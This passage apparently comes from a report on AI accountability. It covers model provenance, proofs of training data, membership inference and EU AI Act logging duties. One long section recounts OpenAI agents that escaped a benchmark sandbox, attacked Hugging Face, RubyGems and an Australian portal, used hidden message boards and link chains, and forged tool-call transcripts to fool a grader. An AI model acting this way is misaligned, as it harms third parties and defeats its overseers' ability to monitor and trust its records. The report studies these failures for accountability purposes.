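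*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers stronger statistical evidence. Models remember text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. Developers normally shuffle their data into a random order, so how well an independently trained model remembers those texts should not correlate with their order. The researchers measured how well more than 40 fine-tuned models predicted the base model's training texts, and compared the results with the order of the texts. In all but six cases, a correlation that strong would arise by chance at most about once in 100 million tries. But the test needs the base developer's training data in their original order, and it works best if the suspect service reveals its token probabilities.

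### Two disputed base models

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, released its model Composer 2 without disclosing that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that this became known after Kimi employees examined the model, while eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users had spotted references to Kimi. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) states that the model extends Kimi K2.5.

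Cursor had a commercial licence through another company, Fireworks, so the dispute was about disclosure, not theft. An employee said only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from the base. Composer 2 is still derived from Kimi K2.5, though the employee's point may be a reasonable argument about who deserves credit. A customer who later learned of a flaw in Kimi would need to know that Composer 2 might have inherited it.

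In a July 2025 dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, an anonymous group reported that a pattern in the model's weights had a correlation of 0.927 with the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Alibaba's, and the group's published analysis disappeared. Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA partly in response, so that anyone can repeat such a comparison.

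### Proving what went into training

The link between a model version and its training data is the hardest to prove, because a developer can record the hash of one dataset and train on another. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes that the developer sign a single hash covering the weights, the data and the training procedure. A verifier then repeats the training and checks that it gives the same weights. Repeating the training takes as much computation as the original run, and small variations in hardware usually prevent an exact match.

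*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term proof-of-training-data for a procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a model. The developer hands over the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier repeats a few parts of the training run and checks the rest with a test that needs less compute.

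The less compute-intensive test relies on a model briefly becoming unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on. The test measures how much weights *W* have memorised a text *d* as *M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen text − loss on *d*, where loss measures how badly the model predicts. Suppose the average loss on unseen text stays at 3.0. If the loss on a claimed training text falls from 3.0 at one checkpoint to 2.8 at the next, its memorisation has risen by 0.2, which suggests that the developer trained on it between those checkpoints.

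The same measure gives an upper limit on how much of the claimed training data the developer skipped. The verifier finds the cut-off below which 10% of unseen texts fall. Skipped texts would behave like unseen ones, so about 10% of them would fall below it too. If 4% of the claimed training texts fall below the cut-off, the developer skipped at most about 40% of them.

A dishonest developer might search for a false dataset that happens to lead to the same weights. To prevent this, the developer has to commit in advance to the random seed that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the original run's computation. But they can easily miss a change to a few data items, and the verifier has to see the secret data and weights.

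Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, point out another weakness, which is that showing a model was trained on the declared data doesn't rule out that it was also trained on undeclared data. Their system instead writes a signed record of every training step, containing hashes of the data and short fingerprints of the weights before and after. It repeats a random sample of steps to check that the declared data produce the recorded change in the weights. A verifier can later check whether a particular item was in the data. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19%.

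Like random audits of a provider's replies, these checks find large frauds more easily than small ones. If the system repeats 1% of training steps, a single false step goes undetected 99% of the time, and one step can hold many poisoned examples. The fast version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with an obfuscated program running on the developer's own machine, which is a weak point if the developer is the suspect.

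Zero-knowledge proofs would remove that assumption, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than inference because it is longer, it involves randomness, and each step depends on the last. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per step for a model with 10 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of current models.

### Testing for training data afterwards

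All of these schemes need the developer's cooperation during training. An author who suspects that a company trained a model on her book has only the finished model to test. Membership inference is an attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular item was in its training data, usually by checking whether the model predicts the item unusually well.

A model may predict a text well because it was trained on that text or because the text is ordinary. An author who offers a high score on a membership inference test as evidence that a model was trained on her book therefore has to show how often the test gives such a score to texts the developer never used. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that she can't, because she would need copies of the model that the developer had trained without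 her book, and nobody can afford to make them for a large model.

Testing the method on newer texts that the model can't have seen doesn't solve this, since newer texts differ in other ways. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known benchmark that compared older Wikipedia articles with recent ones. A simple program that looked only at the words, without using the model, identified 94.7% of the older articles with a false-alarm rate of 5%, which was better than the best published attack.

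Wang and colleagues built a fairer test by taking a model partway through training and comparing texts it had already seen with texts that came later in the same shuffled order. They tried six published attacks on five Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Given one seen and one unseen text, the attacks picked the seen one between 48.7% and 51.3% of the time, about what chance would give. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports better results from an attack that trains many comparison models and needs far more computation, but even that attack stayed below 70% in typical conditions.

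Fine-tuning data are easier to detect, because a model often sees them several times. That might help the firm test whether the contractor's examples went into its model. But Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that such tests often flag items that merely resemble training data, and business letters are very similar to each other. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, showed that a developer can make the texts harder to detect by paraphrasing them before fine-tuning. The nine membership inference attacks they tried did much worse on models trained on the paraphrases, although the models kept the underlying knowledge.

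A developer accused of training on a particular item may be able to fabricate evidence that it didn't. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes a "proof of repudiation", a training record that omits the disputed item but leads to nearly the same model. Requiring developers to commit to their data order in advance, as Choi and colleagues propose, would make such a record much harder to forge.

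Zhang, Das and colleagues suggest better forms of evidence. Before publishing her text, an author can insert a string, called a canary, that she picks at random from, say, 1,000 strings, keeping the other 999 private. If the developer never trained on her text, each string is equally likely to get the highest score from the model, so hers would come first only one time in a thousand. This gives her a known false-alarm rate, which ordinary membership inference lacks. Getting the model to reproduce a long passage word for word is also strong evidence, since it is very unlikely to do that by chance.

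### When the dataset is gone

Courts have relied mostly on documents. According to Ertan and colleagues, the 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* on training with books rested entirely on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model. Preserving such documents is therefore important.

The book authors' copyright case against OpenAI in New York is partly about two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which OpenAI built from books downloaded from Library Genesis, a pirate library. According to Briefly's news digest *NYC judge*, the datasets may have contained more than 100,000 books, and OpenAI deleted them in 2022, a year before any lawsuit. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) reports that OpenAI first gave "non-use" as the reason, then claimed that its reasons were protected by attorney-client privilege.

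In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over its lawyers' messages about the deletion. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) quotes her view that the messages were probably relevant to whether OpenAI had infringed knowingly, which could increase the damages. Judge Sidney Stein reversed the order in February 2026 because OpenAI had not given up its right to confidentiality, according to MLex's *OpenAI discussions about deleting pirated books deemed privileged by US judge* (2026). The authors suing OpenAI therefore know that the datasets existed and that OpenAI deleted them, but they can't read the lawyers' discussion of why.

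A developer can delete a dataset and still keep evidence of its contents by storing a hash of every file. An author can then hash her own copy of a file and check whether the result is on the list. One hash for the whole dataset would be much less useful, because she would have to reassemble the entire collection exactly to check it. The list of file hashes would still miss a different scan of the same book.

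### The EU's public summary of training content

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers have until August 2027 to do this for models already on the market by then. The European Commission's template asks for the approximate amount of text, images and other data, the names of large public datasets, and the most heavily scraped websites, generally the top 10% by volume. Providers must also state whether they used licensed data, their users' data or output from other models, and how they respected copyright holders' requests to opt out.

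The summary doesn't list individual works or include hashes, so an author might learn that the company scraped her publisher's website, but not whether it used her book. The provider writes the summary, and outsiders don't get the data they would need to check it. The summary also wouldn't help the engineering firm with its contractor, because a business that only lightly fine-tunes somebody else's model generally doesn't have to publish one.

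## How did the records hold up when agents caused real harm?

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Neither company knew for several days that the agents were OpenAI's, though nobody disputes it now.

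### Two investigations of one attack

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that AI agents ran from start to finish, but the company didn't know which model powered them. It might have been a commercial model tricked into ignoring its restrictions, or an openly available model with no restrictions.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity in its research systems. Staff traced this to an ExploitGym test and saw no connection with Hugging Face.

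On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in a storage account at another company. They contacted Hugging Face again and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, finds it odd that OpenAI discovered its responsibility by asking for help with revoking credentials. According to OpenAI's report, the matching credentials were a sign that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The server name and the storage account made a coincidence very unlikely. Each company held only part of the evidence needed to make the connection.

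### Where the 17,600 actions came from

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's later forensic timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The commands came from some of the agents' logs, which Hugging Face retrieved while stopping the attack. The logs were on a machine that belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face. A customer of the cloud company Modal had rented it to run code, and the agents had taken it over as a base.

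Hugging Face then matched the commands with its own platform logs, including those of the servers that process datasets. This gave it something close to a second, separately written record, because one set of logs contained the agents' commands and the other contained their effects on Hugging Face's systems. The count of 17,600 actions is a minimum because it includes only those that Hugging Face could recover.

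The logs were also hard to read because the agents had split up and encrypted many of their programs. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days.

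By 16 July, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events but still couldn't name the attacker. Identifying the models required OpenAI's internal records, which showed that an unreleased research model had carried out most of the attack and that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, had also taken part.

### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August.

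OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, and their attacks on OpenAI's own systems continued until 19 July, but both fell outside the investigation, as did OpenAI's handling of the incident. The investigators could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems. They also couldn't run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, so they couldn't repeat a suspect step to see whether the model would do the same thing again.

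OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' written reasoning. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also say they worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but the arrangement is weaker than one in which the investigators set the scope and choose the data.

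They traced about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The board was inside Artifactory, a server that supplied the agents with software packages, and the agents wrote messages by creating folders with the text in the folder names. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The investigators' main sources were a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs. To estimate how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had created each one. They concluded that agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the messages. Many transcripts had gaps, partly because the agents' containers (the isolated environments in which they ran) had restarted and lost recent activity. Allowing for these gaps, the investigators believe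 they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The transcripts also gave only approximate start and end times for each run, so the investigators had to reconstruct the time of each action. They checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

The investigators say that their return visits led them to expand and revise their report significantly. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 that it had selected by searching for use of the message board. When a company selects which of its own logs to share, it therefore helps to know how it chose them.

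### Transcripts that the agents had altered

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain tool calls that agents had faked. The agents had broken out of their containers and replaced part of the software that carries out tool calls, so a transcript could then show one command while the machine ran another. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST".

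In their written reasoning, the agents refer to an automated grader that would read each transcript and check whether the agent had solved its task by the permitted method. OpenAI had set up no such check. The investigators found no sign that the agents were trying to mislead people, but a transcript altered to fool a grader could mislead an investigator just as well.

The faked calls the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the transcripts still showed the steps that prepared them. The agents also showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, where they often described the fakes. But a more careful fake would be harder to find, and the automated search missed some fakes that the investigators later came across, so their count is probably too low.

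*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* argues that storing hashes outside the company would have made it harder to rewrite records captured before any tampering, though it would not have stopped the agents from communicating. External hashes would have helped with the message board, which OpenAI copied on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the machines hosting it. The investigators saw no agent succeed in editing or deleting a message, but couldn't rule it out. Hashes stored outside OpenAI on 13 July would have let them check whether anyone changed the existing messages over the following week.

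Hashes stored elsewhere would not have exposed the faked tool calls, because those records were false when they were written. Detecting them would have required a separate process that the agents couldn't reach, keeping its own record of tool calls.

### AI analysts that adopted the agents' view

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had to switch off the model's hacking filters for this work because they had caused problems at first, as other companies' filters had for Hugging Face. The agents generated well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of them by hand.

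Errors in the analysis went unnoticed for some time. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

The investigators also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one run, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change, with a harmless-looking description, to a private Hugging Face code repository. The first analysis didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it said the first analysis might have *overstated* the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

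GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators used for analysis, was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators noticed no deliberate lie in its analysis but say they might not have detected one. Using another company's model would have reduced this concern, though that model might still have adopted the agents' view. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the analysis agents' descriptions of what particular agents intended, because the investigators could check the counts against two sets of records.

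### What strangers found on public websites

Outsiders later found a large record of the attack without help from either company. Three people at a start-up called Parse and five other researchers wrote Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September. The Parse team had learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. While looking for traces of those attempts, they found a dozen shortened web links in the public results of a link-scanning tool.

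The agents could fetch web pages but not send data to them, so they stored their programs in almost a million short links. Each link contained a fragment of code and the address of the next link. The researchers collected the links and reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of code and data. One chain formed a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network, and another referred to OpenAI's Artifactory server.

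Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own evidence. It knew that the agents had used link shorteners but not about this list of links, which had stayed public for more than two months. The contents included Hugging Face's credentials, which it had revoked in July. Hugging Face had evidently learned what the agents sent but had not found every place where they left copies.

The recovered code is good evidence of what the agents tried to do, but it often can't show whether they succeeded. For instance, it includes attempts to search Hugging Face's internal Slack messages and to solve the puzzles that websites use to block robots. DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector*, a copy of a New York Times article, reports that it is unclear whether these attempts worked. Only the logs of the attacked systems could show whether they did.

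A threat-intelligence team found a smaller record in two public Hugging Face repositories that the agents had used to pass files to each other. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026) reports that the team listed 544 files and retrieved 510 of them, including commands, their output and stolen files. The upload times cover eight hours and 36 minutes of an attack that lasted about 108 hours. For those eight and a half hours, the team could partly reconstruct the attack command by command.

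In October, the forensics firm Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI's agents had collected data from 55 websites, including those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Mayo Clinic. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government websites*, the agents used private accounts on a link-scanning service and then deleted the records or left them inaccessible. The firm couldn't establish whether the agents were covering their tracks or working around restrictions in a test. Outsiders can't inspect private scans the way the Parse team inspected the public one that led it to the Hugging Face links.

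### Agreement on who, disagreement on why

*Deviant Machines* (2026) observes that the three main accounts agree on who attacked Hugging Face but disagree on why. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked so they could trick it. OpenAI reports that most of the agents already had the correct answers, but that their reasoning mentioned a second check on how they had got those answers.

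The difference probably comes from the records each party had. Hugging Face could see commands and the files they opened, including five datasets apparently related to hacking benchmarks and their solutions, so theft of the answers was a sensible conclusion. The transcripts also contained the agents' written reasoning, which often described their tasks as impossible and the known answers as unusable. That makes the account by Wijk and colleagues more convincing, although written reasoning can omit the real cause of an action and AI analysts did most of the reading.

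### An Australian portal and a software library

In two other cases involving OpenAI's agents, the time between the events and any public dispute about them was either much shorter or much longer, depending on who was looking.

| | Hugging Face | Australian portal | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' activity | 9–13 July | June | May |
| First to notice it | Hugging Face, during the attack | OpenAI, in August | RubyGems, during the attack |
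| First to tie it to OpenAI | Both companies, on 20 July | OpenAI | Outside researchers, in September |
| OpenAI's notice to the victim | 20 July | 10 September | None before the researchers' report, by their account |

In the Australian case, an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a government portal for Medicare statistics. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the breach in August while reviewing "misaligned model activity". OpenAI emailed a general government mailbox on 10 September, and the national cyber security centre learned of the breach on 15 September.

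OpenAI says that the agent accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, not patient records. Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* reports that Australian authorities were also investigating why the government's systems had missed the intrusion. As of late September, they had not established whether the agent had entered three other government websites. The government had ordered an urgent review and was seeking advice on whether to refer the matter to the federal police.

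RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language, noticed immediately that it was under attack, but nobody publicly identified the source for four months. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* dates the first malicious packages to 5 May. More than 2,000 arrived on 11 and 12 May, and RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for four days. The packages made another site's servers fetch public documents from UK government websites.

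In September, the Nightingale Collective, a non-profit, attributed the packages to OpenAI's agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* cites as evidence that hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names or author fields. The agents had also fetched 49 of the same files as agents that had taken over a German wiki, and used the same retrieval methods. OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

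The "oai" labels are weak evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible, because anyone can put "oai" in a package name. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds the resemblance to the wiki case the most convincing point. That seems right, since someone framing OpenAI would have had to copy its agents' habits months before anyone had published them. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information".

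That confirmation doesn't cover the most serious finding, an attempt on 12 May to steal users' keys through a flaw that RubyGems fixed only in July. As of mid-September, RubyGems had reviewed its records and found no evidence that the attempt had worked, while the Nightingale Collective said it couldn't rule out that it had.

### Recording, reading and sharing

Poor record-keeping caused some of the trouble. Many of OpenAI's test runs used the same Artifactory credential, so a log of account names couldn't distinguish one agent from another. Restarts wiped parts of transcripts, and agents faked other parts. Investigators still recovered most of the activity on the message board.

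The larger failure was in reading the records, because OpenAI had warnings well before the attack on Hugging Face. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious network scanning. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and found the message board, but the on-call responders advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

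On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked Artifactory offline, staff found that an intruder had administrator access to it. They took that copy of Artifactory out of service, kept its storage and blocked the known flaws. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the board's significance, and that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

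Those alerts could matter under the proposed liability rules for hacking by agents. But the outside investigators' terms excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the only public explanation of why staff let the tests continue is the company's own.

The two companies shared information quickly once they had linked the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI. Information came out much more slowly in other cases. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters revealed it, and that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. Australia did not learn until September of a breach that OpenAI had found in August.

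According to Willison, either OpenAI still couldn't find the RubyGems attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it knew about the attack and chose not to tell RubyGems. Outsiders can't tell which, because only OpenAI's internal records could show it.

OpenAI told the New York Times that it expects its review of such incidents, and its notices to affected organisations, "to take months". Unless an incident-reporting law sets an earlier deadline, some victims may not learn of an attack until long after it happened. With no reason to keep their logs from that day, they may by then have deleted the only record they could use to check OpenAI's account.

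## What does the law require to be kept, and what limits keeping it?

No general law in the EU or the US requires a company to keep the logs of its AI agents, so a company that deletes its logs before it learns of an attack has often broken no rule. The EU's AI Act comes closest, but its logging duties cover only uses classed as high-risk, and they don't apply yet. Logs also contain personal data, and data-protection law limits what a company may keep and for how long, so a company can be at fault for keeping too much as well as too little.

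### When an agent counts as high-risk

The AI Act never mentions agents, as Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) points out, so an agent's legal status depends on its use. An agent can be high-risk if it is used for a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, staff management, credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, education, law enforcement or migration. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device or a lift.

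The engineering firm's correspondence agent does none of these things, so the Act wouldn't require anyone to log the email that leaked the drawing. The logging requirement would apply to an agent that ranked the firm's job applicants. If staff routinely asked the correspondence agent to rank applicants, the firm might become the legal provider of a high-risk system, because Article 25 gives the provider's duties to a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

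The company that developed the underlying model still has separate duties for general-purpose models. These include producing technical documentation and a summary of training content, but not keeping the model's replies. The Act therefore lets the provider delete its stored copy of the conversation, which is probably the engineering firm's best evidence against the provider.

Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems from high-risk classification if they pose no significant risk, for example because they don't materially influence a decision. An agent that only converts applications into a standard format might qualify, but one that ranks people would not, because systems that profile individuals are excluded from the exemption. Help Net Security considers the exemption hard to use for any agent that calls tools and acts on the results. According to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus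 Final Green Light*, a provider that relies on the exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on the classification in May 2026.

### The new dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to products under Annex I from 2 August 2028. The regulation cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons compliance had become harder than expected.

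According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready. It also describes an exemption that could matter more than the delay. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could therefore run for years without the required logging.

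Agents change often, so companies and regulators will probably disagree about which changes are significant. Replacing the model might count as significant, while editing the system prompt might not. A regulator would need a dated history of the system's models and settings to settle the matter, but Article 12 does not require an exempt provider to log one.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. An AI feature that only assists users, improves performance or automates a task no longer counts as one, even inside a regulated product. Machinery will get its own rules, which must carry over the AI Act's duties on logs and incidents, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

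### What providers and deployers must record and keep

| Article | Who | Duty | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Lifetime of the system |
| 18 | Provider | Keep technical and quality documentation | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs it controls | At least 6 months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs it controls | At least 6 months |
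| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Usually within 15 days |

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to allow for "the automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". Notes that staff write manually don't satisfy it. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must help identify situations that could make the system a risk or amount to a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the system after its release, and help the deployer monitor its operation.

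A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. A log could hardly help identify one without recording the model version, but the Act lists almost no fields that a log must contain, and the model version isn't among them.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Its logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For a search that finds no match, the log therefore needs only the start and end times and the database. A draft European standard defines operational use as a continuous period during which the system is active. If regulators interpret "use" the same way, one start time and one end time could cover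 a whole day of scanning.

Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the deployer each keep the logs they control. If a supplier hosts the recruitment agent, the supplier holds most of the logs, and the firm has to keep only what reaches its own systems. The Act doesn't require either party to give the other a copy. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records they already have to keep under financial law.

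Six months is short compared with the time people have to bring a claim. In England, for instance, a party to a contract generally has six years to sue. An applicant whom the agent rejected in January might learn in September that it had favoured men, and by then the firm may have deleted the log. However, the retention period must also suit the system's purpose, so she could argue that six months was too short for recruitment.

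Article 18 requires the provider to keep documentation for ten years, such as documents about the system's design and tests and the declaration that it complies with the Act. If a system launched in January 2028, a regulator could ask in 2037 how the provider had meant it to work, long after the provider had deleted the record of how the system treated any particular applicant.

### Reporting a serious incident

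Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. The provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later. Serious incidents include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

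The article also protects evidence. The provider must investigate, but before it informs the authorities it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is the closest the Act comes to a rule against removing evidence after an accident, and it covers logs only by implication.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026 because it isn't among the postponed provisions. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the Article 73 duty probably has little practical effect before then.

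Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. This duty arguably covered the attack on Hugging Face, because one of the two models involved was already on sale. Hugging Face still wouldn't have learned anything through it, because the report goes to the regulator.

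### What the Act leaves open

Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not require a log to be tamper-evident, so the provider may store it in an ordinary file that its administrators can edit. The Act also does not require a second writer or an outside party that holds a checkpoint. If a recruitment agent's harness recorded the wrong ranking and kept that record safely for six months, it would satisfy the storage rule, and a regulator who read the log might not notice the error.

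Courts routinely accept ordinary business records and let the other side attack them, so a Help Net Security article goes too far in arguing that a log has no value as evidence if its owner can silently alter it. Its author, who is building a tool that signs agents' logs, also expects any scheme that keeps the signing key out of the agent's reach to satisfy the purpose of Article 12. That may be right, but the log still wouldn't convince an applicant if the company that runs the agent holds the key.

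The Act's logs are mainly for regulators and the companies themselves. Authorities can demand them from the provider. Article 86 gives a rejected applicant the right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision, but the deployer writes that explanation, and the article gives the applicant no right to check it against the log.

A company that breaks the logging rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller firms, the maximum is the lower of the two). For an injured person, the revised EU Product Liability Directive may be more useful. It covers software in products sold after 9 December 2026. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. A manufacturer with no log to disclose could be worse off than one with a log that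 contains damaging evidence. The directive covers harm to individuals, such as injury or damage to private property, so it wouldn't help the engineering firm's client.

### What the standards add

Companies that follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers, once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. Few companies will voluntarily do what such a standard leaves out.

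No harmonised standard for logging has been published yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard and describes the rest as still in development. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management under Article 17.

Two draft standards cover logging. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on how AI systems should log events. prEN 18229-1, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, builds on it and ties it to the Act. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither was finished by early June, with the international text at final draft and the European one at public enquiry. The catalogue entry for prEN 18229-1 gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, which would leave companies about six months before the first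 deadline. Publication might come sooner, because the standards bodies now let a draft skip its last formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

CEN's *prEN 18229-1* defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct the system's functioning from its automatic logs. The reconstruction must be complete enough for an authority or the provider to check whether the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This test is useful and stricter than the wording of Article 12, but a log could pass it without showing who gave the agent an instruction or whether anyone approved a particular email.

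The same draft requires the provider to keep logs of a hazard that could cause irreversible harm until somebody could identify the harm and attribute it. For a recruitment agent that wrongly rejects people, that might be well over six months if the company classes a lost job as irreversible harm.

CEN's draft standard *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* makes risk the main basis for deciding which events to log. The company must document its criteria, the accuracy of its timestamps, and what the system does when the log's memory is full. Logs may also come from outside observers, such as a mail gateway, but the draft doesn't require this. The company must identify its own requirements for the logs' integrity and confidentiality. The draft lists checking entries for tampering only as a step that logging "can include".

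The 2025 draft would require logs to contain error codes, failed operations, retries, fallbacks and notices to users, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE. This would probably cover the refused and repeated tool calls that the SWE-agent harness left out of its logs. The draft also calls for user identifiers "where privacy permits", which gives a company a reason to leave them out, even though a dispute over authority depends on them.

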